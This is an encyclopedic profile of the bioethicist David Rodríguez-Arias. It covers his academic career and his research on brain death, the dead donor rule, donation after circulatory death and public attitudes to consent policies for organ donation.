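# David Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen: his career and work in bioethics and the ethics of AI

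## Who is David Rodríguez-Arias, and what posts has he held?

David Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen is a Spanish philosopher who works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. He teaches at the University of Granada. Most of his writing concerns the end of life: how doctors determine that someone has died, the terms on which people become organ donors, and which decisions patients and families may make when death is near. Much of his research is empirical bioethics, which combines surveys, interviews and experiments with philosophical argument. He has also co-written a smaller set of papers on artificial intelligence and neurotechnology.

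A conference biography, *David Rodriguez-Arias*, lists his current posts. He is full professor in the University of Granada's Department of Philosophy I and directs the Cátedra Youngner de Bioética Empírica (CYBE), the university's chair in empirical bioethics. He leads INEDyTO, a research group on the ethics of organ donation and the end of life. He is also vice-director of FiloLab, a Granada philosophy unit designated a "Scientific Unit of Excellence", and adjunct professor at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio.

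The biography is undated, but it must have been written after he became a full professor in spring 2024, and nothing newer contradicts it. The University of Granada's *Grupos y líneas de investigación*, a 2026 department list, includes him under both CYBE and FiloLab but doesn't give his titles. His university profile, *David Rodriguez Arias Vailhen*, also lists the adjunct post. The profile's text is partly out of date, since it describes him as an associate professor under a heading that gives the higher rank.

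### Salamanca and Paris

Rodríguez-Arias took a degree in philosophy at the University of Salamanca in 2001 and a master's in biomedical ethics at the Université Paris-Descartes in 2002. He then worked towards a doctorate at each university, one in moral philosophy and one in medical ethics, under José María García Gómez-Heras and Christian Hervé. The fullest record of these years is his CV of May 2020, in the database of Spain's foundation for science and technology, FECYT (2020). Its biography gives December 2008 as the date of both doctorates, but its degree table gives 2009 for the Paris one.

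The Salamanca thesis is titled *Muerte cerebral y trasplantes de órganos: aspectos internacionales y éticos* ("Brain death and organ transplants: international and ethical aspects"), and the University of Granada lists both its supervisors. He mentions two honours alongside the two doctorates in his CV: best dissertation defended in the philosophy department in 2009, and a national bioethics prize from the Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation, which is based in Barcelona and funds bioethics work. He gives no year for the Grífols prize.

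Nearly everything he has done since depends on the subject of his thesis, brain death. Doctors declare brain death when a patient has irreversibly lost all brain function. Typically, a haemorrhage or head injury has destroyed the brain while a ventilator keeps filling the lungs. The heart can beat without signals from the brain as long as it gets oxygen, so the patient is legally dead but still warm, with a pulse and organs in good condition. How a donor dies matters a great deal to transplant surgeons because organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops reaching them.

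The other route is donation after circulatory death, in which doctors declare death because heartbeat and circulation have stopped, and surgeons remove the organs soon afterwards. The donation is "uncontrolled" when it follows a failed resuscitation, such as when someone collapses in the street and the ambulance crew cannot restart their heart. On both routes, doctors must follow the dead donor rule, which lets them take vital organs only from people who are already dead and forbids causing death by taking them. Whether they comply therefore depends on how death is defined. Surgeons break the rule if a patient with a dead brain and a beating heart is not really dead, or if doctors could still have restarted a heart that stopped a few minutes ago. Rodríguez-Arias has argued about both possibilities since his thesis.

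During his doctoral years he led INCONFUSE, a study that ran from January 2005 to 2008 and examined the concept of death used by health professionals in France, Spain and the United States. The Agence de la Biomédecine, the French state agency responsible for transplantation, funded it with €45,000, and the partners were his two universities and Case Western. His FECYT CV also lists six author's contracts with INSERM, the French national institute for medical research, and one with the Institut Necker, all between 2003 and 2008 and each for nine to eleven months. In the same period he wrote ten texts for INSERM's ethics website, on subjects from research with Alzheimer's patients to the Spanish transplant system.

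His early publications cover a wider range of topics than his thesis. He published his first book, *Una muerte razonable* ("A reasonable death"), in 2004. With Hervé and Grégoire Moutel, he edited two volumes on medical research, one in French (2006) and one in Spanish (2008). His chapters in the Spanish volume discuss research on children, old people, detainees and soldiers, as well as trials in developing countries. He still lists research ethics among his interests, but most of his work is now on other topics.

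### The years between 2008 and 2014

Rodríguez-Arias's CV lists projects but no employment between his doctorates and his arrival in Granada, and it gives a job title for only one of those projects. From May 2008 to May 2011 he was project manager for a work package of REMEDiE, a European Commission project on regenerative medicine, which tries to repair or replace damaged tissue. Andrew Webster led the project, which had a budget of about €1.3 million, and Rodríguez-Arias took part through the University of the Basque Country. The work led him to topics further from transplants. In 2011 he co-edited an issue of the applied-ethics journal *Dilemata* on regenerative medicine, and in 2013 he and two colleagues published a chapter on cloning and the Oviedo Convention, the European treaty on human rights and biomedicine.

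After that, most of his projects were at the CSIC, Spain's national research council. Since 2009 he had belonged to an applied-ethics project that Txetxu Ausín directed at the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy. From June 2011 to June 2014 he worked on another of Ausín's projects, KONTUZ!, about the precautionary principle, which says that people should guard against a serious harm before they have full proof of it. He also led a small project at the CSIC, ODISEAS, on organ donation in Spanish emergency ambulance services. Over the same years he stayed connected to Salamanca through a series of projects on bioethics and citizenship under Teresa López de la Vieja.

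The Basque university most likely employed him until 2011, and the CSIC from then until 2014. This is uncertain because the host of a project need not employ everyone who works on it, and in December 2008, when REMEDiE was already under way, he signed another ten-month contract with INSERM.

### Granada

He came to Granada in 2014 as a Ramón y Cajal researcher, on a contract that the Spanish state awards by national competition and that often leads to a permanent post. He still had that status in May 2020. Plaza y Valdés' *Sobre las autoras y autores* (2018), the contributors' notes to a book of October 2018, lists him as vice-director of FiloLab. He joined the Andalusian Bioethics Committee on 30 November of that year, as FiloLab-UGR's *David Rodríguez-Arias* (2018) announced. In 2020 he was executive director of the Spanish branch of Academics Stand Against Poverty, an association of scholars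 who work on global poverty. He also belongs to ELPAT, the European transplant society ESOT's section for ethics, law and psychology, which has more than 160 experts.

Spain's state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published both of his promotions. The University of Granada held a competition for associate professorships (*profesor titular*, a permanent civil-service post) in 2020, and the rector appointed him on 23 October (*Resolución de 23 de octubre de 2020, de la Universidad de Granada*, 2020). The notice gave his field as "Philosophy", which the university corrected to Moral Philosophy six weeks later (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2020).

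He became *catedrático*, or full professor, the highest rank in a Spanish university, in the same field. The competition dates from late 2023. The rector signed the appointment on 26 April 2024, and the Boletín Oficial del Estado published it on 6 May as *Resolución de 26 de abril de 2024, de la Universidad de Granada* (2024). New professors had twenty working days from publication to take up their posts, so he will have held the chair since early June 2024 at the latest. The conference biography lists him as "Professor of Bioethics", which describes his work but is not the official name of his field.

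He has been a visiting fellow at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York; the Joint Centre for Bioethics at the University of Toronto; Case Western Reserve; and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. None of his biographies dates these stays. Oxford was probably the last, because an older biography from his Ramón y Cajal years, LMU Munich's *David Rodríguez-Arias*, lists only the three North American centres. He had added Oxford to his biography by 2020.

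Of the four, Case Western has mattered most, judging by the joint papers that followed. The University of Granada's list of joint publications, *Paz, conflictos y violencia en el mundo actual*, contains five papers he wrote with co-authors at Case Western between 2007 and 2017. The first compares French and American views of advance directives, the documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The other four are about determining death or donation after death.

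### The projects he has led

In the FECYT CV he names himself as leader of four research projects.

| Project | Dates | Funder and sum | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCONFUSE | January 2005 to 2008 | Agence de la Biomédecine, €45,000 | Concepts of death among health professionals in three countries |
| ODISEAS | July 2011 to July 2012 | €6,000, at the CSIC; no funder listed | Organ donation in Spanish ambulance services |
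| INTERFACES | April 2016 to May 2018 | Instituto de Salud Carlos III | Ethics of brain-computer interfaces |
| INEDyTO | January 2018 to January 2021 | Spanish Ministry of Economy, Industry and Competitiveness | Ethics of organ donation and transplantation |

A fifth project, RESPONDE, may belong with them, but the space for its leader is blank in the CV. The project, on ethical ways to increase organ donation in Europe, ran at Granada from November 2015 to March 2017 with €62,400 from the Spanish economy ministry.

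INTERFACES is the only one of the four projects that is not about death or donors. INEDyTO, short for *Investigación en Ética de la Donación y el Trasplante de Órganos*, is the one that has lasted. Its first grant was for research on the ethics of organ donation and transplantation, as the name describes. INEDyTO is now also the name of an interdisciplinary group, and its subject has widened to end-of-life care in general.

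It is now in its third phase, INEDyTO 3, under which CYBE began a series of four film screenings in September 2026. The university announced the series in Canal UGR's *La Cátedra Youngner de Bioética Empírica organiza un ciclo de Cinefórum*. The first film was Alejandro Amenábar's *Mar adentro* (2004), about a man who wants to die after almost thirty years in bed following an accident. Miguel Melguizo, a retired family doctor, moderates the discussions.

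### CYBE

A *cátedra* of this kind is a unit for research and teaching, with a director and members, and is separate from the professorship that Rodríguez-Arias holds. CYBE seems to be fairly new, since he does not mention it in his CV of May 2020. By October 2025 it had a postdoctoral researcher, Nerea Molina Morales. The Granada biomedical institute ibs.GRANADA (2025) reported her work and placed CYBE within FiloLab.

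The name almost certainly honours Stuart Youngner, whom Bionity's *Stuart J. Youngner* describes as a psychiatrist who headed the bioethics department at Case Western's medical school. He and Rodríguez-Arias have published together since 2008, when they and Alberto Molina asked in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* whether individuals should choose their own definition of death. The link is also institutional, since Case Western's logo appears next to Granada's at the foot of CYBE's website.

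In the 2026 list, nine people in the Department of Philosophy I, including Rodríguez-Arias, name CYBE among their research groups. Their work gives a fair idea of the chair's range. Molina Morales won a Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation grant in 2025 for a project on abandoned frozen embryos and whether other people might use them to have children. Luis Espericueta, a doctoral student, leads the Ariadna project on grief after euthanasia in Spain, according to his conference biography. Gonzalo Díaz Cobacho and Alberto Molina Pérez had another grant from the foundation for *Pluralismo y muerte*, a project on the different criteria doctors use to determine death and what health professionals think of that variety. This project is very close to the questions in Rodríguez-Arias's own thesis.

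CYBE's main new project is a course called SENDA, which first runs from 18 January 2027. The name is Spanish for "path" and an acronym for support in ethics and norms for decisions in end-of-life care. According to CYBE's *Microcredencial en Bioética y Final de Vida*, the course is a microcredential, a short university qualification, worth 10 European credits or 250 hours of work. It has 60 places, in person or online, and the standard fee is €277.34. Enrolment opened on 1 December 2026. The course is for health professionals and for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in law, the social sciences and the health sciences. CYBE will consider students of philosophy or the health sciences only in exceptional cases, and they must have already taken a bioethics course.

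Classes are on Monday and Tuesday afternoons until 2 March, and participants then have until 6 April to finish a supervised final project, which they must defend. Two of the seven modules deal with medical assistance in dying. The others cover the legal framework, palliative care and sedation, life support and the refusal of treatment, organ donation, and health policy and research.

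## What has he argued about brain death and the dead donor rule?

Rodríguez-Arias thinks that surgeons already take organs from people who may not be dead, and that they can be right to do so when the donor has agreed and can no longer be harmed. He would therefore allow exceptions to the dead donor rule. He objects to the usual alternative, which is to keep the rule and adjust the definition of death until the donors fit it.

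He made this case with Maxwell Smith and Neil Lazar in "Donation After Circulatory Death: Burying the Dead Donor Rule" (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2011). He defended the same proposal in Spanish in *Una cuestión de vida o muerte* ("A matter of life and death", 2011).

The Spanish article opens with the case of Salvador, a 45-year-old who wants to give a kidney to his 7-year-old daughter, Laura, who is doing badly on dialysis. Doctors refuse because his heart disease makes the surgery too dangerous. He then has a heart attack that leaves him in a possibly permanent vegetative state. His wife asks the doctors to honour his wish, and they agree that losing a kidney would not harm him now, but a law on living donors who lack mental capacity forbids it. When he dies more than two years later, surgeons remove his organs, but Laura is by then too ill for a transplant and the kidneys go to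 strangers. That law is separate from the dead donor rule, but the case illustrates what Rodríguez-Arias thinks should count, including the donor's wishes and whether donation would harm him.

### Why he doubts that brain death is death

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as a new criterion of death. Rodríguez-Arias calls brain death a *subterfugio*, a dodge that kept doctors from facing homicide charges when they switched off ventilators and removed organs. The law at that time treated letting a patient die in this way as illegal euthanasia, so it was easier to say that the patient was already dead.

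He thinks the committee thereby avoided some moral questions: who should get scarce intensive care, when doctors may stop treatment, and whether it could ever be right to cause a donor's death to save someone else. Many countries have since openly debated when doctors may stop treatment, and competent adults can now refuse life support. He wants the same kind of debate about donors. He returned to the history in a 2017 paper that links the origin of brain death to the need for donors. He returned to the ethics of transplantation in the 2018 book *El coste ético de salvar vidas* ("The ethical cost of saving lives").

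The argument also needs a reason to doubt that these patients are dead, because a definition can have a convenient origin and still be correct. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (Joffe, Khaira and de Caen, 2021) gives the fullest version of that reason. The standard justification for brain death was that the brain holds the organism together, and that without it the body is only a collection of parts that will soon fail. But in 1998 the neurologist D. Alan Shewmon described patients whose bodies had not failed. Fifteen lasted two months and seven lasted more than six months. In a later case, a ventilator and tube feeding sustained a boy diagnosed at age 4 for twenty years, mostly at home. Such patients can heal wounds, fight infections, go through puberty and carry a pregnancy. Rodríguez-Arias also relies on Shewmon's work, and in *Ni vivo ni muerto, sino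 todo lo contrario* (2013) he wrote that the legal criteria for death still lacked conceptual and scientific support.

Defenders of brain death can drop the claim that the brain holds the body together. Shemie and Gardiner (2018), in *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, say that people die when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness and all brainstem functions, including the drive to breathe. On that view, Shewmon's patients were dead, and a machine sustained their circulation. This position is better than the old one, but it's a view about which functions matter most, and observing more such patients couldn't confirm it. Rodríguez-Arias objects that doctors present this kind of choice as a medical finding.

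### How long must a heart have stopped?

Whether donation after circulatory death avoids the problem depends on what "irreversible" means. Everyone agrees that a person whose circulation has stopped irreversibly is dead, but Rodríguez-Arias points out that "irreversible" is a prediction about what will happen, and that people use the word more or less strictly. On the strictest reading, no technology anywhere could restart the heart. On a looser one, nothing available at that place and time could. On the loosest, doctors could restart it but have decided with the patient or family not to.

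He argues that controlled donation, in which the heart stops after a planned withdrawal of life support, depends on the loosest reading. Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues (2011), in *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, describe the usual sequence. The patient or family decides to stop life support and then agrees to donation. Staff withdraw treatment and wait. If circulation stops within an hour or two, doctors watch for another 2 to 10 minutes, declare death, and hand over to the surgeons. Le Dorze, Charpentier and colleagues (2025), in *cDCDD and Heart Procurement*, give the timings in France, and Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, report what a European panel recommends. For one patient, the clock would run like this:

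| Time since circulation stopped | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 seconds | Consciousness and the brain's electrical activity have gone, if they had not gone already | Shemie and Gardiner |
| 1 min 15 s | One American protocol lets retrieval begin | Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen |
| 2 to 10 min | Doctors declare death, at a time that varies by hospital and country, and surgeons start | Joffe and colleagues |
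| 4 min 20 s | Latest point at which a heart restarted by itself in a large study of patients taken off life support | Procaccio and colleagues |
| 5 min | French doctors declare death; the European panel's minimum wait | Le Dorze and colleagues; Procaccio and colleagues |
| About 20 min | French teams start pumping blood through the abdominal organs | Le Dorze and colleagues |

In a hospital that waits two minutes after the heart stops, surgeons are already at work by minute three. Chest compressions instead of surgery might have restarted the heart and restored some brain function, but nobody tries them because the patient or family has refused resuscitation. That refusal is a good reason not to resuscitate, but it's hard to see how it makes the patient dead.

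Joffe and colleagues borrow an example from the physician Robert Truog in which three patients are in the same physical state. The first is a donor and counts as dead. The second is being resuscitated and counts as alive. The third was going to be a donor, but at minute five the parents change their minds and demand resuscitation, so this patient also counts as alive. If death is a state of the body, all three must be dead or all three alive. The philosopher Don Marquis compares the official reasoning to saying that your china isn't fragile because it would be wrong to break it.

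Rodríguez-Arias reconstructs that reasoning in three steps. Surgeons may take the organs because the patient is dead; the patient is dead because the heart has stopped irreversibly; and the stop is irreversible because doctors made an acceptable decision not to reverse it. The justification therefore depends on a moral decision that appears to be a fact about the heart. He also takes up Marquis's question of how a heart can have stopped irreversibly in one child if it beats in another, as in the case of hearts that surgeons in Denver had successfully transplanted from babies.

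Shemie and Gardiner have a good answer to the question about hearts: circulation to the donor's brain is what matters, so it makes no difference whether the heart can work elsewhere. They also say that death requires only a permanent loss, meaning one that will not in fact be reversed. Most doctors already apply this standard. With modern machines, hospital staff could restore some circulation in many patients whom everyone calls dead, so a strict reading of "irreversible" would disrupt ordinary practice as well as donation.

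This seems to me the strongest reply available, except that it leaves Truog's three patients where they were.

Whether a patient died at minute two or minute fifteen matters in organ donation because a surgeon is operating between those times, though it makes little difference in an ordinary death.

Timing matters more when a team uses a pump to restore blood flow to the abdomen and preserve the organs, because the team has to block the aorta to keep blood from also reaching the brain. Rodríguez-Arias and his colleagues regard this as a covert breach of the dead donor rule, because if any brain activity remained, the block would itself hasten death. Le Dorze and colleagues, writing with the backing of France's two intensive care societies, accept that the technique can look like a way of ensuring death. They answer that the patient has had no circulation for about twenty minutes by then and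 could not return to life, and that a small amount of blood reaching the back of the brain could not restore consciousness. They would still stop the retrieval if signs of brain function appeared and persisted. Their answer is persuasive for France, but less so for a protocol that starts the pump sooner.

### What he would put in the rule's place

He would replace the dead donor rule with a requirement that donors be beyond harm and have consented. *The “Harm Principle” in the Context of Organ Donation* (2015) quotes his paper with Smith and Lazar, in which they write that the way to protect donors is "to be certain that they are beyond suffering" and to respect their autonomy. Rodríguez-Arias also wants the public, not only doctors, to help set the terms.

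In the Spanish article, he says he would allow exceptions for patients with brain death, patients in a permanent vegetative state, and babies with anencephaly, who are born without much of the brain. The adults must have given explicit consent beforehand, and the babies' legal representatives would decide for them. He rejects an exception for prisoners on death row because nobody can be sure that they consent freely and because death would take from them a future they could have enjoyed.

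The list does not include patients whose hearts have just stopped, although his paper with Smith and Lazar is about them. Whether they are beyond harm depends on whether they can still feel anything. The evidence that consciousness is lost within 30 seconds supports his argument, though Shemie and Gardiner use it to defend the dead donor rule.

Two objections are more serious. One is that doctors make mistakes about who will recover. Shemie and Gardiner think proposals to take organs before death ignore this and invite abuse. The objection is strongest for patients in a vegetative state, and Rodríguez-Arias himself notes that experts disagree about whether they retain some awareness. He suggests that these patients could ask in advance for sedation, which would deal with pain but would not help someone who might have woken up.

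The other is that the rule keeps the public's trust. Harvard Medicine (2016) quotes Francis Delmonico, a transplant surgeon and chief medical officer of the New England Organ Bank, as putting trust ahead of expediency. In the same article, critics reply that the rule already does harm by stopping some dying people from donating as they wished.

In response to the argument from trust, Rodríguez-Arias concedes that exceptions might do more harm than good and that the benefits of his proposal might turn out to be theoretical, but he insists that somebody should show this rather than assume it. He cites a survey of more than 1,300 people in Ohio, in which about a third were willing to take organs from patients they had classed as alive. He also reports the bioethicist Robert Veatch's objection that the survey did not establish whether respondents knew what the law said. Nor does approving of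 donation in a hypothetical case show that people would trust a system that openly lets surgeons end lives.

In the one real attempt he describes, the American Medical Association backed donation from living babies with anencephaly in the mid-1990s, then withdrew its support after transplant organisations objected, fearing bad publicity. The episode is better evidence of what those organisations expected than of how the public would have reacted.

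Some people who share his doubts about donors have drawn a different conclusion. In 2011 Ari Joffe and colleagues called for a moratorium on donation after circulatory death until the public knew the facts and donors could give fully informed consent. Ten years later, Joffe and two co-authors came closer to Rodríguez-Arias's position. They recommended abandoning the dead donor rule so that patients diagnosed with brain death could still donate, with changes to consent and to the laws on killing.

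### Rescue or retrieval?

Uncontrolled donation raises a different problem, because nobody has decided to let the patient die. In Spain and France, the main promoters of the practice, crews try to restart the heart for at least thirty minutes before they consider the patient a possible donor.

Rodríguez-Arias and Iván Ortega-Deballon criticised these protocols in *The Lancet* in 2012. They worried that the same patient might be a candidate for further resuscitation or for organ retrieval. In *Casting Light and Doubt on Uncontrolled DCDD Protocols* (2013), written with Youngner and Smith, they traced the spread of the practice to the growing demand for organs.

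Organ preservation and life support overlap partly in their equipment. Shemie and Gardiner compare the pump that preserves a donor's organs to ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body and that hospitals also use to keep patients alive. After a crew stops trying to resuscitate a patient, staff may resume chest compressions and ventilation to preserve the organs. This can send oxygen to the brain again, and Shemie and Gardiner note reports of patients regaining brain function and consciousness when this happens. They defend the dead donor rule but share some of Rodríguez-Arias's concern.

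Hearts also restart on their own more often after failed resuscitation than after a planned withdrawal of life support. Joffe and colleagues count at least 32 published cases, with delays from a few seconds to 33 minutes, though most were not monitored closely enough to time the delay exactly.

Rodríguez-Arias grants, in defence of the protocols, that half an hour of failed resuscitation is a much stricter test than any controlled donor faces. In the Spanish article he calls the irreversibility of the cardiac arrest certain in these cases, but a few lines later he says there are reasons to doubt it for some donors. The two statements are consistent only if "irreversible" means that the crew had no means of restarting the heart. A hospital with ECMO might have had the means. The thirty minutes are therefore weaker evidence of irreversibility than they seem, and whether a patient counts as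 beyond rescue may depend on which hospital the ambulance goes to.

### What health professionals think

Rodríguez-Arias had asked health professionals about these donors in his INCONFUSE study. He and five colleagues, including Youngner, published results in 2013 as "One or two types of death?". One question was whether professionals would take organs from uncontrolled donors they themselves had classed as alive.

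In *Death pluralism* (2023), Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias cite that paper for the finding that most professionals who care for patients with brain death consider brain death a reliable standard. They also report that in a survey in France, Spain and the United States, some 49% of professionals thought doctors should not stop ventilation against the wishes of the family or the earlier wishes of the patient, and 41% thought doctors should not declare death against those wishes.

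A doctor can be sure that a patient is dead and still leave the ventilator on for a day out of kindness or to avoid a lawsuit, so the figures don't establish that nearly half of professionals privately doubt brain death. The 41% is harder to explain this way, because declaring death is supposed to be a matter of fact. Even so, a survey of attitudes can show only that professionals would accommodate disagreement, not that the people who disagree are right.

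### Should people choose their own definition?

In *Should individuals choose their definition of death?* (2008), Rodríguez-Arias, Alberto Molina and Youngner argued that the law shouldn't respond to expert disagreement about brain death by letting each person decide whether it counts as death. They were replying to Alireza Bagheri, who had proposed a choice between two or more socially accepted definitions. They objected that Bagheri had no way to tell the definitions society accepts from those it ought to accept, and that this led directly to a slippery slope. They thought a public discussion of when surgeons may break the dead donor rule would do more for trust than repeatedly moving the line between life and death.

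By 2023 he supported a version of the idea, which he and his co-authors call "weak pluralism" in *Death pluralism*. Gonzalo Díaz-Cobacho, then his doctoral student, wrote the paper's first draft. Díaz-Cobacho's thesis, *Pluralismo en la muerte*, followed in 2024.

Under weak pluralism, a person could reject the brain criterion in a living will, or relatives could report the person's wishes. That person would then stay legally alive on a ventilator until circulation stopped. Nobody would have to choose a criterion, and the right to do so would last only as long as experts disagree. If they reached a consensus, the definition they agreed on would become the standard, and dissenters could ask only for the kind of accommodation that some American states already offer.

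The proposal would limit people's choices to those experts consider reasonable, so nobody could have a decomposing body treated as alive or a healthy young person treated as dead. It is unclear whether the choices would include "higher brain" death, the permanent loss of consciousness. The main proposal offers only the circulatory and brain criteria, but a later passage draws on Veatch and Lainie Ross, whose range also includes higher brain death. Under that criterion, a patient in a permanent vegetative state could count as dead. This matters because such patients are among the exceptions he defended in 2011.

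Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues reject the objection that plural definitions of death are unworkable, because such definitions already exist. Japan lets people choose between the two criteria in agreement with their families, and New Jersey and Israel allow religious objections to brain death. They admit that a son might keep his father legally alive to collect a pension, or hasten his death to inherit a house, but they think the law can limit such abuse, as it does with euthanasia.

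That shows that such a system can operate, but it does not address the cost of intensive care for people who reject the brain criterion, which is close to one of the questions he had accused the Harvard committee of avoiding. Weak pluralism also faces an objection in principle. Truog's example counts against controlled donation because one of two identical bodies is classified as dead and the other as alive, and weak pluralism would write that result into law. Its defenders can reasonably say that the law is only allowing for uncertainty, but doctors who declare death after five minutes can say the same.

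The 2023 paper does not cite the 2008 one, but it supplies some of what the earlier paper found missing in Bagheri's proposal, a limit based on biology and expert disagreement. Someone still has to decide which experts count and how much disagreement is enough.

### The European consensus of 2026

Professional opinion has moved towards a single definition of death. The European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) asked 42 experts from 18 countries to rate a long list of statements in two rounds, and counted 75% agreement as consensus. Procaccio and colleagues report that the panel wanted death to be defined the same way worldwide, as the permanent absence of brain function, whether it follows a brain injury or the loss of circulation.

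The panel also backed the dead donor rule, saying that taking organs before death "should never be permitted", even when death is inevitable and the patient wanted it. That rules out Rodríguez-Arias's main proposal, and a single worldwide definition leaves little room for weak pluralism.

The panel partly supports him on the meaning of "irreversible", though. He had complained that doctors were using a weaker standard than the word implies, and the panel would change the word. It defined a loss of function as permanent if the function will not resume by itself and nobody will reverse the loss, which is very close to his loosest reading of "irreversible". Procaccio and colleagues want countries to revise laws that still use that word.

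The panel agreed on a five-minute minimum wait for adults in controlled donation, but not on which examination should follow it or on the exact definition that countries should adopt. It did not set standards for uncontrolled donation. About three-quarters of its members had at least ten years' experience of donation or transplantation, while ethicists and legal scholars made up about 14% of the specialities listed. Their support for the rule is therefore better evidence of what transplant programmes will accept than of whether the philosophical objections succeed.

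Rodríguez-Arias is not one of the paper's ten authors. He may have been on the panel, since he belongs to ESOT's ethics section and six of the 42 first-round experts worked in Spain, but the paper does not name the panelists.

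## What has he found about consent to donation and end-of-life decisions?

Rodríguez-Arias has surveyed people about death and donation since his doctoral years. All such surveys are open to the objection that what people think does not settle what is right. If nine in ten people thought relatives should be able to overrule a dead person's decision to donate, they could all be mistaken, however many people were surveyed.

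Moral arguments usually have factual premises, which surveys can test. An opt-out law treats a person's silence as agreement to donate, which is reasonable only if people know that the law does this. If a survey finds that most people have never heard of the rule, that removes one reason for thinking it right, although a survey can't show whether opt-out is right or wrong.

In *Should the family have a role in deceased organ donation decision-making?* (2022), Molina-Pérez, Delgado and colleagues add a democratic argument. They treat public knowledge of and support for a policy as measures of how well a country governs donation. They want policies that a majority can support and that do little damage to the values of those who disagree. This reply is weaker because people can understand and support a policy that is wrong, but it still gives governments a reason to ask the public.

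### Does opt-out produce more donors?

Countries with opt-out systems tend to have more donors, and several, including Chile, Wales, the Netherlands and England, have switched to opt-out since 2010. In *Differential impact of opt-in, opt-out policies on deceased organ donation rates*, Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado (2022) concluded that the legal default could directly produce very little of the difference, as long as doctors consult families.

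A dead person may have agreed to donate, refused, or expressed no wish. The family may be in favour, against, or impossible to consult. That makes nine combinations, and in eight of them opt-in and opt-out lead to the same result. If the person expressed no wish but the family has a view, for instance, doctors follow the family under either system. The two differ only when doctors know neither the person's wish nor the family's, perhaps because there are no close relatives or they can't agree. Doctors may then take the organs under opt-out but not under opt-in.

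In a hypothetical country with 100 potential donors a year, 30 had agreed to donate, 10 had refused and 60 had left no stated wish. Families block donation in 3 of the 30 cases where the person had agreed. Of the 60 cases with no stated wish, families say yes in 35 and no in 22, and doctors get no answer in the other 3.

| Whose wishes count | Donors under opt-in | Donors under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
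| Only the dead person's | 30 | 90 |
| The dead person's and the family's | 62 | 65 |

The new law, which replaces opt-in with opt-out, triples the number of donors if doctors ignore families but adds three donors if doctors consult them. Consulting families more than doubles donation under opt-in, because families say yes on behalf of people who never recorded a wish, and cuts it by over a quarter under opt-out.

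The real figures follow the same pattern. In the Netherlands in 2018, two years before the country adopted opt-out, 43% of 1,039 potential donors had left no wish and had families who refused. Doctors knew neither the potential donor's wish nor the family's in only 4% of cases. Across the six countries with the fullest records, that share ranged from 0% to 4%. Less complete data from other countries mostly fell between 0% and 5%, with Brazil and South Africa above that. Sweden's figure is 2% in one dataset and above 5% in another, which shows how rough the numbers are.

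Doctors don't always use the default even when they may. Molina-Pérez and colleagues found records from France, Sweden and Türkiye of cases in which staff did not remove organs because they could not reach relatives. A stricter law also doesn't necessarily end the family's influence. Relatives in France have had no legal right to object since 2017 and can only report what the dead person wanted, yet objections had risen to 37% by April 2022, and to 46% in the Paris region.

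The weak point of the analysis is its assumption that changing the law would not change anyone's answers. Supporters of opt-out can reply that the law is meant to change them, since a family that thinks of donation as normal may refuse less often. The three authors acknowledge that they left out such indirect effects. After Wales switched to opt-out, more families agreed to donation, possibly because of publicity and better-trained nurses, while Chile and Brazil saw a backlash. Studies of the overall effect still disagree, according to *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, a cross-country comparison. The 2022 paper therefore leaves open whether opt-out works, but shows that if opt-out does work, it must do so mostly by changing what people and their families say.

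Governments have also been slow to take decisions away from families. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* covers countries that moved to opt-out between 2000 and 2023, and all of them began with a version that relatives could override.

### Spain's success and its problems

People often credit Spain's donation rate to its opt-out law. In 2020 Spain had more than 25 deceased donors per million people, while Greece, which also usually counts as an opt-out country, had 4.6.

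Rodríguez-Arias, Linda Wright and David Paredes discussed Spain's record in a 2010 *Lancet* article, "Success factors and ethical challenges of the Spanish Model of organ donation". The usual explanation for Spain's success is organisational. *The Spanish Transplantation System*, from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, attributes it mainly to full-time transplant coordinators. These specially trained intensive care doctors look for potential donors and talk to their relatives. *Ten lessons from the Spanish model of organ donation and transplantation*, a later review, adds close relations with the media, intensive staff training and a thorough system of reimbursement.

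The same arrangement causes some of the ethical difficulty. Coordinators look for donors in wards where colleagues are still trying to save patients, and they ask relatives about donation at one of the worst moments of their lives. The law raises another problem because it presumes the consent of people who may not know the law exists.

### What people know and want

Rodríguez-Arias and his colleagues have gathered much evidence on that ignorance. In *Public knowledge and attitudes towards consent policies for organ donation in Europe* (2019), Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that people in opt-out countries know less about their consent system than people in opt-in countries. This is the reverse of what is needed, because knowing the rule matters more under opt-out.

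The 2022 review of the family's role used the same search of European studies from 2008 to 2017. Of the 1,482 results, 33 had usable data on families. With some exceptions, only a minority of respondents knew what relatives could decide. Most wanted the family to decide when the dead person had expressed no wish. When the person had agreed to donate, answers depended on whether respondents imagined themselves as the donor or as the grieving relative.

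To make such answers comparable, Janet Delgado and others had sorted the family's role into four levels. Relatives may have no role, act as witnesses to what the person wanted, decide if the person did not, or have full authority to overrule the person's wishes. Rodríguez-Arias, Delgado, Ivar Hannikainen and their co-authors used this scale to survey 2,193 university students in eight countries (Molina-Pérez, Werner-Felmayer and colleagues, 2022, *Attitudes of European students towards family decision-making and the harmonisation of consent*).

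Nearly 82% of those who answered said relatives should not be able to overrule a dead person's consent. They split 52% to 48% on whether relatives should decide when the person had left no wish. Most students in Austria, Belgium and Spain wrongly thought their law let relatives decide in that case, and most in Spain, Greece and Slovenia did not know their country had an opt-out system.

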